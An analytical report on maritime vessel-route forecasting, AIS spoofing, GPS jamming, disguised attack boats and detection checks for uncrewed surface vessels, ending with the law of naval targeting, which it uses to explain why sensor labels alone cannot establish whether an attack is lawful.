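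Software can group old AIS tracks into common routes and count how many ships took each branch. If 70 of 100 earlier tankers turned north at a certain buoy, the forecast gives the next tanker a 70% chance of doing so. *AIS-Based Vessel Trajectory Prediction Using Memory-Augmented Neural Networks* (2026) describes a newer variant, which stores past tracks, retrieves those that resemble the present one and builds the forecast from how they continued. On data from the Gulf of Mexico and the New York Bight, it beat several neural networks that had no such memory. These methods assume that a vessel has the same reasons for its route as the vessels before it, which is usually true of merchant ships but may not be true of patrol boats.

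Neural sequence models learn from many tracks how one stretch of movement tends to follow another. In *TrAISformer* (2021), Nguyen and Fablet divide latitude, longitude, speed and course into narrow ranges. The network uses a ship's past reports to calculate how probable each range is at the next time step. Software picks one range for each quantity, adds the result to the track and repeats the calculation. If it picks at random according to the probabilities, each run produces a different route.

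Forecasting several routes is useful when a ship approaches an island that it may pass on either side. A network trained to minimise its average error and limited to one forecast may predict a course between the two routes, which runs into the island. *Probabilistic Maritime Trajectory Prediction in Complex Scenarios Using Deep Learning* (Sørensen, Heiselberg and Heiselberg, 2022) describes a network that gives probabilities for future positions instead of a single point. Both kinds of network depend on new traffic resembling the training data, and when it doesn't, they can still produce a smooth and plausible route.

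### Recent tests against simple methods

*Protocol before progress* (Raisi and Nazarzehi Had, 2026) is the most useful recent comparison of forecasting programs. It uses a month of Danish AIS traffic from May 2026 and a month of traffic off Houston and Galveston from June 2023. Each program received three hours of a ship's track and forecast the next three. No ship in the main test appeared in the training data. The table gives the average distance in kilometres between forecast and true positions in Danish waters.

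| Method | 1 hour | 2 hours | 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant course and speed, one forecast | 3.56 | 9.47 | 16.53 |
| TrAISformer, one forecast | 2.23 | 5.08 | 8.46 |
| Constant course and speed with random variations, best of 16 | 2.21 | 5.36 | 9.00 |
| TrAISformer, best of 16 | 1.05 | 2.14 | 3.36 |

The network's single forecast cut the error by 37% at one hour and by about half at three hours. The American results were similar. At one hour, the error was 2.20 km for the network and 3.69 km for the straight line.

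The lower two rows show the effect of a common scoring rule. The program makes 16 forecasts, and the tester counts only the one that came closest to the true position. An operator can't pick the closest forecast, because the true position isn't known yet. Scored this way, a straight line with random variations did about as well at one hour as the network's single forecast. The 0.89 km that Nguyen and Fablet originally reported for one hour was also a best-of-16 figure.

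Raisi and Nazarzehi Had also measured the effect of including the same ships in both the training and test data. TrAISformer's one-hour error fell by 23% in the Danish data and 24.5% in the American data, because the network had learned the habits of individual ships. With the largest version of the network, the error fell by 67%, though that figure comes from a single run. A navy forecasting the routes of unfamiliar vessels should disregard this gain.

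Schiøtz, Hage and colleagues (2026), in *CRHT*, reject best-of-16 scoring as unsuitable for surveillance. They used three months of Danish ship traffic from 2025. At one hour, a Kalman filter missed the ship's final position by 3.60 km on average and their new network missed it by 2.07 km. At two hours, the errors were 8.86 km and 5.85 km. The network's error averaged over every point along the first hour's path was 1.21 km, so a buyer should ask whether a maker is quoting the error at the final position or the average along the path.

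Such averages don't show how forecasts fail in individual cases. When one ship turned north around the Danish island of Bornholm, the Kalman filter and TrAISformer both forecast a path onto the island, while the new network's forecast followed the turn. In another case, TrAISformer forecast a realistic turn to the east, but the ship turned west.

Over ten minutes, a straight-line forecast, which assumes constant course and speed, is much harder to beat. *EnvShip* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared methods in Danish, American, Greek and Norwegian waters. In Danish waters, the straight line had an average error along the path of 92 metres, compared with 86 metres for the best network, which also received a map of the shoreline. In Norwegian waters, the straight line was more accurate, with an error of 108 metres against 128. The amount of turning mattered more than the choice of method.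 In Danish waters, the straight line's error rose from 27 metres for the ships that turned least to 383 metres for those that turned most, where the best network's error was still 276 metres.

Networks help most with longer forecasts and turning ships, but an error of 2.23 km (1.2 nautical miles) is much larger than the area a zoom lens can cover at once. At a distance of three miles, a lens with a three-degree field of view covers a strip only about 0.16 miles wide. After an hour without contact, the forecast gives an operator a place to start searching, but someone still has to identify any ship found there.

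### Ships missing from the data

None of these three studies gives a separate error for warships, and all three used only vessels that were broadcasting AIS. Schiøtz and colleagues kept only tankers and cargo ships, and removed voyages shorter than four hours and reports of speeds above 30 knots. Their vessel-type and speed filters would each have excluded a drone boat running at 35 knots.

The other two studies include fishing boats and some other small craft, but their data-cleaning rules also affect the result. Ma and colleagues treated 25 knots as the limit for a fishing vessel, and Raisi and Nazarzehi Had ended a track whenever a vessel sent no reports for more than 30 minutes. These rules are sensible for removing faulty reports from civilian data, but they may also remove a smuggler's fast run or a period when a patrol boat stops transmitting, which a naval user would particularly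 want the program to handle.

All the traffic was peacetime traffic from Danish waters in 2025 and 2026, American waters in 2023 and 2025, Greek waters in 2019 and Norwegian waters in 2025.

The networks were also given longer tracks than a USV will often have. Raisi and Nazarzehi Had supplied three hours of track, Schiøtz and colleagues more than five, and Ma and colleagues at least ten minutes. A small boat that appears on radar four miles away may have a track of only two or three minutes, and these results don't show how well a network would forecast its route from that.

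### Testing a stated uncertainty region

Some programs draw a region around the forecast position and attach a percentage, such as "90% within this ellipse". To check the percentage, the assessor can save each region when the program issues it, later record whether the ship was inside, and count how often it was. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) uses this standard measure, called coverage, which is the share of forecasts whose stated range contains the true value.

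Of 400 regions given a 90% chance of containing the ship, about 360 should contain it. Chance can move the count by about 12 in either direction, so 350 is acceptable, while 300 shows that the program is overconfident. This margin assumes that the 400 forecasts are independent. If they all concern the same five ferries, they provide much less evidence.

Forecast regions can have the right coverage overall and still be dangerously unreliable for some ships. Suppose 900 ships go straight and 100 turn. If the regions contain 97% of the first group and 27% of the second, overall coverage is exactly 90%, but an operator would be badly misled about any ship that turns. *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Emergency Medical Dispatch* (2026), which forecasts ambulance travel times, shows how to look for this problem by checking coverage at several stated percentages and within groups of trips. Its most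 stable method aimed for 90% coverage and achieved between 88.9% and 91.6% in four groups sorted by distance. A naval assessor could check coverage separately for groups such as turning ships, small boats, coastal waters and forecasts of different lengths.

The assessor also needs the size of the regions, because a program could reach perfect coverage by drawing a circle round the whole strait. Another useful figure is how often the error stays below the limit that matters for a particular decision. For example, an operator who needs the ship within a camera's view could set the limit at half the width of that view. *Reliability comparison of vessel trajectory prediction models via Probability of Detection* (2025) calculates the probability of staying below such a limit for ships on the Rhine, minute by minute and separately for different combinations of meeting and overtaking.

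Conformal prediction can correct regions that are too small. Engineers take 99 forecasts that were not used in training, measure the error of each and sort the errors by size. For 90% coverage, they use the 90th smallest error as the radius for the next forecast. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) explains that this works for complex networks and needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. But the next forecast must come from the same conditions as the earlier ones.

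### When war changes the traffic

War can change shipping patterns within days. After Houthi forces began attacking merchant ships in the Red Sea in late 2023, many shipping companies sent their vessels round southern Africa instead. Ships near a conflict may also wait for an escort, keep closer to a friendly coast or stop broadcasting their positions. A network trained on the old traffic may keep forecasting that ships will return to lanes they have abandoned.

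The nearest published evidence comes from tests in unfamiliar waters. When Raisi and Nazarzehi Had trained TrAISformer on one side of a line of longitude and tested it on the other, its one-hour error rose from 2.2 to 15.0 km in Denmark and to 24.6 km in the United States. The straight-line forecast was off by only 3.0 km on the Danish test side. The main cause was technical, since TrAISformer learns about fixed ranges of longitude and had no training on the new ones. A smaller network that measures movement from the ship's latest position was more accurate, but its error in Denmark was still 5.9 km, almost twice that of the straight line.

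Ma and colleagues found a much smaller loss of accuracy in ten-minute forecasts. Their best network using only ship tracks, trained on data from Danish waters, had an average error of 87 metres there and 102 metres in American waters, where a straight-line forecast had an error of 107 metres. Short forecasts depend more on how hulls move than on where ships usually go, so a change of routes would probably affect them less than forecasts of an hour or more. Neither experiment reproduces wartime conditions, in which crews behave differently along the same coastline.

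The uncertainty regions also become less reliable. If the errors follow a bell curve in both directions and then double in size, a region that used to contain 90% of ships will contain only 44%. *CUQDS* (Huang, He and Miao, 2025) describes a method that keeps adjusting its regions as conditions change. Such a method needs a steady supply of true positions, which ships that have gone silent don't provide.

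A simple safeguard is to run the straight-line method alongside the network and compare both forecasts with the latest known positions. The straight-line method doesn't rely on traffic history, which can go out of date. If the network is no longer more accurate than the straight-line method, or if coverage falls well below the stated percentage, operators have a reason to stop relying on the network's longer forecasts.

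### Unusual movement and intent

Anomaly detection software looks for movement that differs from normal traffic. *Explainable Failure Prediction and Prevention in Maritime* (2026) lists five common types of anomaly in AIS data: leaving the usual route, unexpected activity, late arrival in port, a close approach between two vessels and entry into a forbidden zone. The software can detect that a ship has left its usual route by comparing its movement with the forecast and raising an alarm when the gap exceeds a threshold.

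The alarm threshold determines much of the workload. The cleaned Danish data contained 13,892 tracks for one day in May 2026. A detector that flagged the most unusual 1% would have raised about 139 alarms, even if no vessel was hostile. *Redefining Maritime Anomaly Detection via Equation-Grounded Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) argues that useful labels require knowledge of shipping as well as statistical rarity. War makes this worse, because a detector trained on pre-war traffic will flag many ordinary ships when operators have the least time to examine them.

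Even a correct alarm doesn't establish what the crew intends. Suppose a container ship's owner tells the captain that the destination port has closed. The ship leaves the traffic lane, turns 60 degrees and speeds up to reach another port before the tide falls. Its new course will take it within a mile of an anchored warship. The software correctly forecasts the close pass and raises an alarm about the unusual turn, but the crew only wants to unload its cargo. The software doesn't have the owner's message, which explains the turn.

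A fishing boat can look more threatening still. It leaves harbour at night without AIS, circles slowly near the warship for three hours and then heads straight towards it at full speed. It circled there because its nets were in the water, and it is now returning to its harbour, which lies beyond the warship. A crew scouting the warship before an attack could leave a track with the same positions, speeds and courses, so better forecasting can't separate the two cases.

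Operators need evidence besides the track, such as an answer by radio, confirmation from the port or a closer look at the deck. None of it is conclusive, since a crew can lie on the radio or carry nets it never uses. A normal track does not prove peaceful intent either, because an attacker can follow the traffic lane at an ordinary speed or broadcast false positions to make its track look normal.

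If a program displays "hostile intent: 80%", an assessor should ask what data it used besides movement and how its makers established the true intent of the crews in their test data. A safer display would show three separate statements: "expected to pass one mile from the warship at 19:40", "left the usual lane at 19:05" and "purpose unknown".

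## Disguise, false signals and hidden vessels

An opponent can remove or falsify most of the evidence behind the label and the forecast. A crew can switch off AIS or broadcast false data, a transmitter ashore can disrupt the satellite signals ships use to navigate, and an explosive boat can look like a fishing boat. Movement is harder to fake on radar, but radar doesn't provide a ship's name or type. Honest crews also stop broadcasting or broadcast wrong positions, often in the same waters and because of the same war.

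### False and missing AIS

AIS messages are easy to falsify because they carry no proof of who sent them. The crew enters the ship's name and type, and a satellite-navigation receiver supplies the position.

Some crews falsify the position of their own ship. In February 2023, four tankers broadcast elaborate tracks in the western Black Sea while they were hundreds of miles away, according to Global Fishing Watch, an organisation that monitors ships with public data.

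Other false tracks do not come from any ship. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes an investigation that began with AIS tracks showing nine Swedish naval vessels on manoeuvres on 4 and 5 February 2021. The Swedish Navy confirmed that the positions were false. Analysts found a technical pattern in the messages, searched a worldwide archive for it, and found it in parts of the tracks of nearly a hundred US and European naval vessels between August 2020 and July 2021.

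The analysts then compared the tracks of 15 of these vessels, from seven countries, with satellite images from the same times. None of the 15 was where its suspect track put it, but images from periods of normal broadcasting always showed a ship in the right place. One image should have shown the *Bruce C. Heezen*, a 100-metre American survey ship, but it showed two nearby trawlers, 35 and 27 metres long, and no survey ship.

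In the most dangerous case, AIS data showed the British destroyer HMS *Defender* and a Dutch frigate sailing from Odesa to the naval base at Sevastopol in Russian-occupied Crimea on 18 and 19 June 2021, while a live webcam showed them still in Odesa. On 23 June *Defender* actually passed through waters off Crimea that Russia claims, and Russian forces say they fired warning shots and dropped bombs in its path. Global Fishing Watch warns that a false track could be used to justify an attack. Such a track would be much harder to refute if the ship were at sea, with no webcam nearby.

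Nobody has established who made these tracks. They entered public data through shore stations, and satellites did not pick them up, so ships nearby may never have received them by radio. A USV using only its own AIS receiver might not have picked up the false tracks, but an operations room that adds an internet feed to its display might have shown them.

In a more recent case of false signalling, an Iranian supertanker that may not exist appeared on ship-tracking websites on 22 November 2026. It was named *Khat Shekan*, or "Line Breaker", and by the next day its signals put it beyond the American blockade outside the Strait of Hormuz. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) reports why analysts doubted it. The ship had no International Maritime Organization number, which a vessel keeps throughout its working life, and no recorded voyage before that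 weekend. Several tracking services did not list it at all. Checking for an IMO number works well for a supertanker, but it would not expose a false fishing boat, because most small boats don't have one.

A real ship at its true position may still broadcast a false nationality. UKMTO's *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026), from the British office that takes reports from merchant ships, lists five false flags among about 40 transits of the Strait of Hormuz in early August. UKMTO adds that its traffic map leaves out ships that crossed without transmitting, and there may be many of them. Gulf News' *Strait of Hormuz crisis* reports that 101 ships crossed with American help from 22 to 24 October, about 34 a day, while visible AIS traffic ranged from single figures to roughly the low teens. The two counts use different methods, but the gap suggests that a display based on AIS would miss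 much of the traffic.

### Disturbed satellite navigation

Jamming drowns out the faint signals from navigation satellites with radio noise, so a ship's receiver can no longer determine its position. Spoofing replaces those signals with counterfeit ones, so the receiver calculates a false position. In both cases, the ship's AIS may broadcast bad data even though the crew has done nothing dishonest.

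Iran had jammed the navigation of foreign ships before, but interference around the Strait of Hormuz became much heavier after its war with the United States began on 28 February 2026. On 10 March, ships off the United Arab Emirates seemed to be sailing in straight lines towards the strait. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the tracking company MarineTraffic showed that the tracks were false by comparing them with the ships' reported headings. A route-forecasting program that received only the positions would have predicted many ships entering the strait.

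In May, signals from about 120 ships placed them in a circle an hour's drive inland from Abu Dhabi, reporting speeds of nearly 50 knots while their positions stayed fixed, according to Rigzone's *Ship Signals Erratic as Hormuz Tensions Escalate*. Software can reject such data with a simple rule against ships on land and impossible speeds. False tracks over open water at ordinary speeds are harder to catch and have to be checked against headings or radar.

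Published figures for the interference are large, but they cover different areas and count different things, so together they don't show a trend. Schuler reports more than 600 disruption events in one day in March. An expert told a British parliamentary hearing that jamming affected 970 ships a day in the strait in June (The National, *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming*, 2026). The data company Windward counted 293 jammed vessels in the Gulf and the Gulf of Oman on 21 October. UKMTO reported in August that interference was below its March peak. In November the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2026), which issues security advisories to merchant ships, reported that interference had increased in the Gulf.

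Responsibility is also unclear. The National reports that Iran is the main suspect. But a maritime analyst told Rigzone that the Emirates and other Gulf states had probably caused the May disturbance by switching on electronic defences after Iranian missile and drone attacks. The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf* also mentions Qatar as a possible source. Jacobs notes in *GPS is getting jammed in the Strait of Hormuz* that neither Iran nor any foreign military had acknowledged involvement. A false position near Hormuz is therefore poor evidence that the ship broadcasting it is at fault.

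The same interference can give a USV a false reading of its own position. Its radar still measures the distance and direction of a contact correctly, but the software puts the contact in the wrong place on the chart. A ship's accurate AIS position then doesn't match its radar echo, or a boat in open water appears to be inside a forbidden zone.

Crews can check their position by radar, landmarks and stars. Britain's coastguard agency advised mariners in October to practise these methods, according to PortNews' *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS*. A Danish researcher quoted in the article also recommends controlled reception pattern antennas, which can reduce their sensitivity in the direction of a jammer. ClassNK, a Japanese body that sets standards for ships, now has guidelines for equipment that detects jamming and spoofing and warns the crew. A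 USV's operators need an equivalent warning, because they may otherwise mistake a wrong position for a correct one.

### Decoys and craft made to look civilian

Houthi forces have attacked merchant ships in the Red Sea with fishing boats that look like local civilian boats, some carrying dummies that made them look crewed. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, cites these attacks as the reason for a Duke University study of how a port could detect a disguised boat. A classifier that labels such a boat "fishing boat" has identified the hull correctly, so better image recognition alone won't solve the problem.

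A decoy gives a sensor something false to detect. A small float with a metal reflector can return a radar echo as strong as that of a much larger vessel. Many yachts carry reflectors to help ships notice them, so a strong echo does not prove that a vessel is large or that anyone is trying to deceive. At close range a camera can distinguish a float from a ship.

### The Duke University study

Reifschneider studied a shore defence in which cameras label approaching boats and radar tracks them. He tested the cameras against adversarial patches, printed patterns designed to make a neural network err. He then tested whether a boat's movement could reveal an attacker that the cameras had labelled harmless.

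The camera test used three detectors trained on 25,262 images with 71,501 labelled vessels. Only 261 of the images were in the USV class. On shore images of undisguised USVs, the detectors found the boat 91–96% of the time and gave it the right class 84–96% of the time.

The patches used colours and textures that a printer could reproduce, but Reifschneider added them to the images digitally and never put one on a boat. He tested the patches against each detector on only 33 to 37 images. The patches hid the boat in 18–29% of attempts when their designer knew the detector or had a related one. They hid it in 5–8% of attempts against a detector of a different design, though bad viewing conditions raised that rate to as much as 16.7%.

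None of the 420 tested configurations changed a hostile label into a benign one. If they had been independent trials, the true success rate would probably be below 1%. But they reused the same few dozen images and one method of making patches, so the evidence is weaker than independent trials would provide. Reifschneider cites earlier work in which a patch changed a detector's label from "car" to "bus" in over 90% of trials.

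A boat hidden from the camera by a patch still appears on radar. A presence check would therefore catch it, because the check raises an alarm when a radar track has no matching camera detection. The check would miss a boat disguised as a pleasure craft, because the camera detects that boat and labels it harmless. Disguise also requires no knowledge of the detector. The rest of the study assumes that a disguise has worked and examines whether the boat moves as its label would suggest.

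No public recordings of USV attacks exist, so Reifschneider built simulated attacks from real traffic. He took a week of American AIS data from June 2023, with 153,811 voyages by 30,053 vessels, and used 95,849 tracks of benign vessels to learn ordinary movement. Each simulated attack began with a boat's recorded approach to a port site. At a chosen distance, the simulation replaced the rest of the track with a run towards the site. He used AIS positions in place of radar throughout.

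Reifschneider compared two simple checks. The speed check flags a boat that moves unusually fast for its label. The closing-rate check measures how quickly the distance to the protected site shrinks. A boat passing the site at 20 knots has a closing rate of zero at its nearest point, while a boat heading straight for it at the same speed has a closing rate of 20 knots. Pleasure boats often go fast but less often head straight for a berth at speed, so the closing-rate check can use a lower limit. He set each limit to flag about 5% of the benign encounters he had reserved for this purpose.

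The table gives the share of simulated attacks flagged when a boat labelled as recreational began a direct run within four nautical miles of the site. The last column gives the false-alarm rate on separate benign traffic of all types.

| | 15 knots | 20 knots | 30 knots | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed check | 11.5% | 11.5% | 96.2% | 2.8% |
| Closing-rate check | 94.2% | 95.1% | 99.0% | 4.3% |

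At 15 and 20 knots, most of the speed check's flags were false alarms that the real boat's recorded movement also set off. The closing-rate check did better than three more complex statistical methods, the best of which flagged about 80% of attacks at these speeds. The camera's label contributed less than one might expect, since the check still flagged 91.3% of attacks at 15 knots and 90.3% at 20 when every type of vessel had the same closing-rate limit.

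Flagging a boat on either check produced false alarms in 37 of 757 benign encounters, or 4.9%. Recreational craft accounted for 31 of these in 253 encounters, or 12.3%, while all other types of vessel together produced six in 504. If 200 pleasure boats approached a harbour over a summer weekend, about 25 would be flagged. If there were also one attacker and the checks caught it, only about one flag in 26 would be correct. The false alarms would probably be manageable at a port with little pleasure traffic, but might be exhausting at a marina.

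Detection also has to come early enough. When a 30-knot run began four miles out, the closing-rate check gave a median warning of 5.3 minutes. When the run began at one mile or less, the check gave no useful warning, and a late turn towards the site could reduce the warning to about a minute. Some slower or indirect approaches set off neither check. However, a boat that stays below the closing-rate limit from six miles out takes about half an hour to arrive, which gives the defenders time to send somebody to look.

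The study included no field trials. The simulated boats changed speed instantly, and the simulation assumed that software always matched a radar track to the right camera detection. The benign traffic included no small boats without AIS, although a port would have many of them. The 121 simulated attacks in the main comparison came from just 56 recorded voyages. Reifschneider therefore presents the figures as a way to compare the checks, not as estimates of performance at sea.

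### From a shore mast to a boat's camera

The camera results carry over poorly to a USV. Reifschneider used images from moving vessels only for training, so no test image had the low, unsteady viewpoint of a small boat. He also attacked only images of boats that measured at least 32 pixels on the shorter side. On a boat ten pixels long, a patch would be too small to see, and the classifier would have little detail to use even without one.

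If a USV's presence check raised an alarm for every radar track without a camera detection, many alarms would come from ordinary detection errors rather than deception. In the 2026 contest for small onboard computers, the best program missed about 30% of obstacles even though no one was trying to deceive it.

The closing-rate check is more promising because it needs only a track and the position of the ship or site to protect. But the USV's own movement can distort the result. If a USV travels at 20 knots towards a drifting fishing boat, the distance between them shrinks at about 20 knots even though the boat is hardly moving. The software has to subtract the USV's movement or, if the USV is guarding an anchored tanker, measure how fast the boat is approaching the tanker. Radar can supply the positions of the boat and the tanker relative to the USV, so the second method can work without satellite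 navigation. Navies would still have to set the limits from local traffic, since ships in a narrow strait approach one another in ways that boats near an American berth do not.

### What a second sensor can settle

Comparing sensors helps because a deception that works on one often leaves evidence in another. Satellite images showed no ships at the positions given by the false warship tracks, and a patch that hides a boat from a camera does not change its radar echo. Radar can also show that a disguised boat is approaching fast, and if the boat slows down to avoid this, the defenders have more time.

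Comparing sources helps much less when they share a weakness. A ship's AIS and its electronic chart may both take their position from the same satellite receiver, so their agreement does not rule out interference. A daylight camera and an infrared camera both record a hull's shape, so a disguise that changes the shape can mislead both. Global Fishing Watch found that the organisers of simulated sailing races had fed invented yachts into a public AIS site, which passed the data on to other providers. An analyst who found one of these yachts on three websites would have been looking at copies of the same false data.

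When AIS and radar disagree, something is wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't identify the cause. If AIS puts a tanker five miles from its radar echo, the crew may be broadcasting a false position, someone may be spoofing the ship's receiver, or the software may have matched the AIS message to the wrong echo. Interference is more likely if many ships show similar errors at once, while an operator has more reason to look at a ship if it is the only one affected.

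Sometimes all the available sensors together are not enough to identify a vessel. On the night of 6 November 2026, a merchant ship in the Bab el-Mandeb strait, at the southern end of the Red Sea, detected a small radar contact heading towards Yemen. It seemed to have no lights, and the crew couldn't identify it by eye. At about 22:45 UTC it exploded, and a fire burned on the water for more than half an hour. Nobody sent a distress call. JMIC (2026) lists the identity of the contact and the cause of the explosion as unknown. Radar had shown the contact's presence and direction, which were not enough to distinguish an attack boat from a boat smuggling fuel.

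Checking a ship's ownership, cargo and destination usually requires documents. JMIC's *Blockade Enforcement* (2026) tells neutral ships near the American blockade to expect questions by radio and possibly a search, and to have port clearance, registration and cargo papers ready. A USV can relay the questions and film the ship, but it has no crew to go aboard and open a hold.

### Harmless boats that look suspicious

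Most small boats aren't required to carry an AIS transmitter, so a missing signal is normal. Suppose 1,000 small boats pass a USV, five of them are hostile, and all five send no signal. If 600 of the 995 harmless boats also send no signal, a boat without one has a 0.8% chance of being hostile, compared with 0.5% for any boat. Software that gives a missing signal much weight in its threat score will mostly raise the scores of fishing boats.

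Transmitters also fail or send wrong data. Global Fishing Watch's analysts have found ship tracks crossing Antarctica and circling in the Utah desert, and they list faulty equipment as one possible cause. Interference can also make ships appear to behave suspiciously. Gulf News reports that on 21 October 2026 Windward recorded 8,487 false meetings between ships in the Gulf and the Gulf of Oman. A close approach between two vessels is a standard anomaly in AIS data because smugglers transfer cargo at sea. A detector without protection against spoofing could therefore have raised thousands of false alarms.

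Many captains have good reason to switch off working AIS transmitters. According to JMIC's advisory of 12 November, Iranian attacks, radio challenges and pressure to change route continued in the Strait of Hormuz, "particularly for AIS-on vessels". The National reports 29 vessels struck in October and another 17 attacks on ships in the strait by 17 November. But naval forces expect ships in the neighbouring Gulf of Oman to keep AIS on "unless constrained by security threats", according to the same advisory. A captain who switches AIS off to avoid attack in the strait can therefore attract a warship by leaving it off in the Gulf of Oman.

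Disguised attack boats add to the danger for real fishing crews. Once attackers have used dummies, a watcher can no longer be sure that the figures on a deck are people, and may mistake a tired crew sitting still for dummies. A real crew may also fail to answer a radio call because it has no radio, doesn't understand English or is busy with its nets.

As with unusual routes, a display can protect such people by showing each fact separately. "No AIS received" is normal for a small boat. If the display shows "AIS stopped at 18:20", the operator can try to find out why, perhaps by checking whether signals from nearby ships stopped at the same time. "AIS position two miles from radar echo" may indicate interference.

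## Deciding whether a vessel may lawfully be attacked

Even when software correctly labels a contact "tanker", with no deception and every sensor in agreement, the officer reading the label still doesn't know whether attacking the ship would be lawful. Two tankers from the same yard can look alike to any camera while one refuels enemy destroyers and the other carries heating oil to a neutral port. Attacking the first would normally be lawful, but deliberately attacking the second would normally be a war crime.

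The difference is that the first tanker is a military objective. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994) gives the usual two-part definition. The object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A ferry can therefore become a military objective when it carries troops to the front, and normally stops being one when it goes back to carrying civilians, even though the ship itself hasn't changed.

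### Treaties, custom and manuals

No single treaty covers all fighting at sea. Treaties bind the states that join them, but customary law, the practices that states follow because they believe the law requires them to, binds other states too. Every state has ratified the Second Geneva Convention of 1949, on the wounded, sick and shipwrecked at sea. The two-part test comes from Additional Protocol I of 1977, which the United States has never ratified. The Protocol's rules on attacks formally cover sea warfare only where it may affect civilians on land, but many states regard its main rules as customary law that applies at sea.

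A manual is binding only if a state orders its forces to follow it. The San Remo experts took part in a personal capacity, according to the manual's abstract in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, and they intended a few provisions to develop the law rather than restate it. A commentary in Defense One (2023) objects to these additions, such as special protection for ships that protect the marine environment, and points out that the drafters did not foresee uncrewed warships. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law began a project to update the manual in 2019.

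Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, a German professor of international law, explains in the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* that some of the experts in that project left because it was slow and wrote a rival, *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare*. The manual, now in its second edition (2025), aims only to restate existing law, but that still required choosing between competing views of what the law is. The same applies to the commentaries of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which military lawyers take seriously but a state may reject. A legal adviser therefore has to know which treaties the state has joined and what its military manual requires, and the answers may differ for an allied ship in the same task group.

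### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell military objectives from civilian objects and to attack only military objectives. Merchant ships count as civilian unless they meet the two-part test. The rule also prohibits attacks not directed at a specific military objective. Programming an explosive boat to hit the first large ship it encounters in a busy strait would break this rule, even if the ship turned out to be a warship.

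Proportionality applies once the target is a military objective. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. There is no formula for this comparison, so a commander has to make it and be able to defend it.

Lawyers disagree about whose lives count in the proportionality assessment. Several experts explain in Just Security's *Expert Q&A on Key Law of Naval Warfare Issues* (2026) that targeting at sea is mainly "platform-based". The crew shares the status of its ship, while civilians on a passing vessel count towards proportionality. The US Navy's handbook generally doesn't require a separate assessment of the people aboard a lawful target unless the commander has particular information about them. Under the ICRC's current commentary on the Second Geneva Convention, civilians and wounded people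 aboard remain relevant. The Newport Manual treats the question as unsettled for passengers on a merchant ship that has become a lawful target. The San Remo experts judged in hindsight that the sinking of the liner *Lusitania* in 1915 was disproportionate because 1,198 people died, even though it was carrying munitions. A clear picture of families on deck from a USV's camera may count as particular information under the US handbook.

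Attackers must take precautions to get these judgements right. Under the San Remo Manual, everyone who plans, decides on or carries out an attack must take all feasible measures to find out whether civilian objects are present and to limit the attack to military objectives. They must choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the harm would be excessive. Additional Protocol I requires "all reasonable precautions" at sea. The Newport Manual reads this as a lower standard than "feasible", but the ICRC sees little practical difference.

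What is feasible depends partly on the equipment available. A commander who can send an uncrewed boat to within 200 metres of a contact has less excuse for attacking based on a ten-pixel image than one whose only alternative is to risk a crew. None of these texts specifies a required percentage of certainty. But in the earlier example, where only 14% of the alarms were true, an alarm would justify taking a closer look but would be a very poor reason to fire.

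### Five contacts

The table lists the main facts for five kinds of vessel in a war between states. Attacking any of them in neutral waters is generally unlawful. A track can help show where a ship is, provided the USV knows its own position.

| Contact | Facts that decide its status | What a camera or track may supply | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy warship | It belongs to the enemy's armed forces and has not surrendered | Hull, guns, flag and number; signs of surrender | Whose it is, if several navies use the same design |
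| Enemy merchant ship | Enemy flag or control; help to enemy forces; resistance to capture | Flag and name; mine-laying; warships in company; failure to stop | Owner, charter, cargo, intelligence work |
| Neutral tanker | Neutral flag and control; help to enemy forces; response to a warning | Flag and name; refuelling a warship; failure to stop | Owner, charter, cargo and its destination; whether the crew heard the warning |
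| Fishing boat | It is small, fishes near the coast, accepts inspection and obeys orders to move | Size, nets, people at work, movements | Whether it scouts for a navy; why it didn't answer |
| Hospital ship | It has official medical status, does only medical work and accepts inspection | White hull, red crosses, visible weapons | Official notification; what is aboard; how it uses its radio |

A classifier is most useful for identifying enemy warships, because a warship is a military objective by nature and an attacker who has positively identified one need not warn it first. The same rule covers naval auxiliaries, such as supply ships and troop transports, but some of these look civilian. Just Security gives the example of the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a merchant ship that the British military had taken into service when Argentina sank it in 1982. A classifier that correctly labelled its hull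 "container ship" would not have identified its military role.

An enemy merchant ship may be captured simply because it is an enemy ship, but that alone does not make it lawful to attack. Doswald-Beck (1995), editor of the official explanation of the San Remo Manual, draws this distinction expressly. Contrario ICL's *When War Reaches the Sea, Who Protects Civilian Sailors?* (2026) explains that the sailors aboard are civilians and may not be deliberately targeted unless they take a direct part in hostilities or serve on a ship that has become a military objective. Under the San Remo Manual, a merchant ship may lose its protection through conduct such as laying mines, carrying troops, supplying warships, gathering intelligence, sailing in an enemy convoy or resisting capture. States differ on how to use this list. The British and Danish manuals treat such conduct as a reason to apply the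 two-part test, whereas the American manual treats persistent refusal to stop as enough to make an enemy merchant ship a military objective.

A neutral flag is only initial evidence that a tanker is neutral, because an enemy government may own or control the ship. Nearly three-quarters of the world's fleet sails under a flag that differs from the owner's nationality, so reading the flag correctly with a camera does little to establish whether the ship is neutral. Neither trading with the enemy nor being armed is enough to make a neutral merchant ship a target, but carrying military materials for the enemy can be. Oil bound for enemy territory can be contraband, meaning goods that a warring state may intercept, but carrying it exposes the ship to attack only if the ship resists after a warning.

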